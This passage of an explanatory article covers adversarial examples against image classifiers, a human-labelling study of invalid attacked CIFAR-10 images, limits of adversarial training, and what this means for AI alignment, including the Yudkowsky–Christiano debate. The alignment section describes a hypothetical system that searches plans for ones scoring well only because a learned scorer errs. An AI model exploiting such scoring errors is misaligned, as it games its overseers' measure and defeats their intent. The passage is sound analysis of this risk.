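The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

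The invalid images are useful evidence about the cause, even though they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. If training has reduced the network's weight on patterns that people ignore, an attacker has to change more of the patterns that people use. This would explain why some attacks on the robust network also fool people, as Gaziv and colleagues found with larger changes to ImageNet pictures.

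Most of the network's errors still don't fit that description, because people could recognise the original class in the other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set. Adversarial training has brought the networks' weaknesses closer to those of people, but Salvatore and colleagues concluded in 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy may be a coincidence. Attacks on a still more robust network would probably change visible features more often, which would lower human accuracy on the resulting images. The human estimate also assumes that people would make no errors on images the network got right, and the attacks were not designed to fool people. The study shows that invalid images exist, but it gives only a rough idea of how common they are because it used just three human labellers, all from the research team.

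### What is at stake for AI alignment

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, see adversarial examples as a small, testable case of a larger problem. Suppose a system learns from human-labelled examples to score how good plans are, and its scores are almost always right. If another system searches an enormous number of plans for the highest score, it may find a plan that scores well only because the first system scored it wrongly.

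In 2018, the alignment writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether methods like those already used for neural networks could produce aligned systems. Christiano hoped they could, with earlier systems helping to train their successors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions that mostly match what their trainers want but contain "weird squiggles" of the kind exposed by adversarial examples, which are inputs that look typical but do not get the intended label. He argued that realistic amounts of extra computing power would not remove the squiggles, and that a powerful system would run into them because its own search produces unusual inputs.

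Christiano guessed that classifying all perturbations of natural images correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He also argued that an AI system doesn't need to reproduce human judgement exactly. It could leave a wide margin around anything that might be catastrophic, and its trainers could keep retraining it on the new inputs it encounters. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of problem whose solutions scale well, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

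The results on CIFAR-10 give both Christiano and Yudkowsky some support. Larger networks and more data have made adversarial training work much better, as Christiano expected. But if the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is even roughly right, current methods can't reach human performance with any practical amount of computing, even for tiny pictures in ten classes and a fixed perturbation limit. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The predicted ceiling of 90% is weaker evidence for his view, because the invalid images may account for much of the shortfall.

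The cause of the squiggles also affects which remedies could work. If they are accidents of training, like Nakkiran's bugs, better training on the same objective might remove them. If they come from patterns that predict the label, a network that ignores those patterns will usually do slightly worse on that objective. Additional natural data would then reinforce the network's use of them, and somebody would have to specify which patterns it should ignore.

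Adversarial training specifies this indirectly, through the perturbation limit. Wei Dai argued in 2024 that it is "merely patching symptoms", for example by making a network rely less on certain features. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network partly fits this description. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could go slightly beyond the limit of 0.3 used in training, as expected if it had learned to round pixels to black or white. But it resisted attacks limited by Euclidean distance, which it had never trained on, though tests with gradient-based attacks may overstate this resistance. The invalid CIFAR-10 images are further evidence against Dai's view, because attackers would have little reason to make a horse look like something else if the network had only learned to ignore a few known tricks.

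Dai's other objection is harder to answer. Adversarial training requires a rule for which changes the attacker may make, and it requires correct labels for the results. For images, researchers assume that everything within a small distance of a photograph keeps the photograph's label. Nobody has a comparable rule for the plans that a superintelligent system might consider. Asking people to judge each plan would be slow and expensive, and people may also be fooled by adversarial examples.

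The assumption about labels sometimes fails even for small pictures. About 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images became invalid when Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best network within the usual limit. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training create invalid images too. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to call a picture a horse when people no longer see one.
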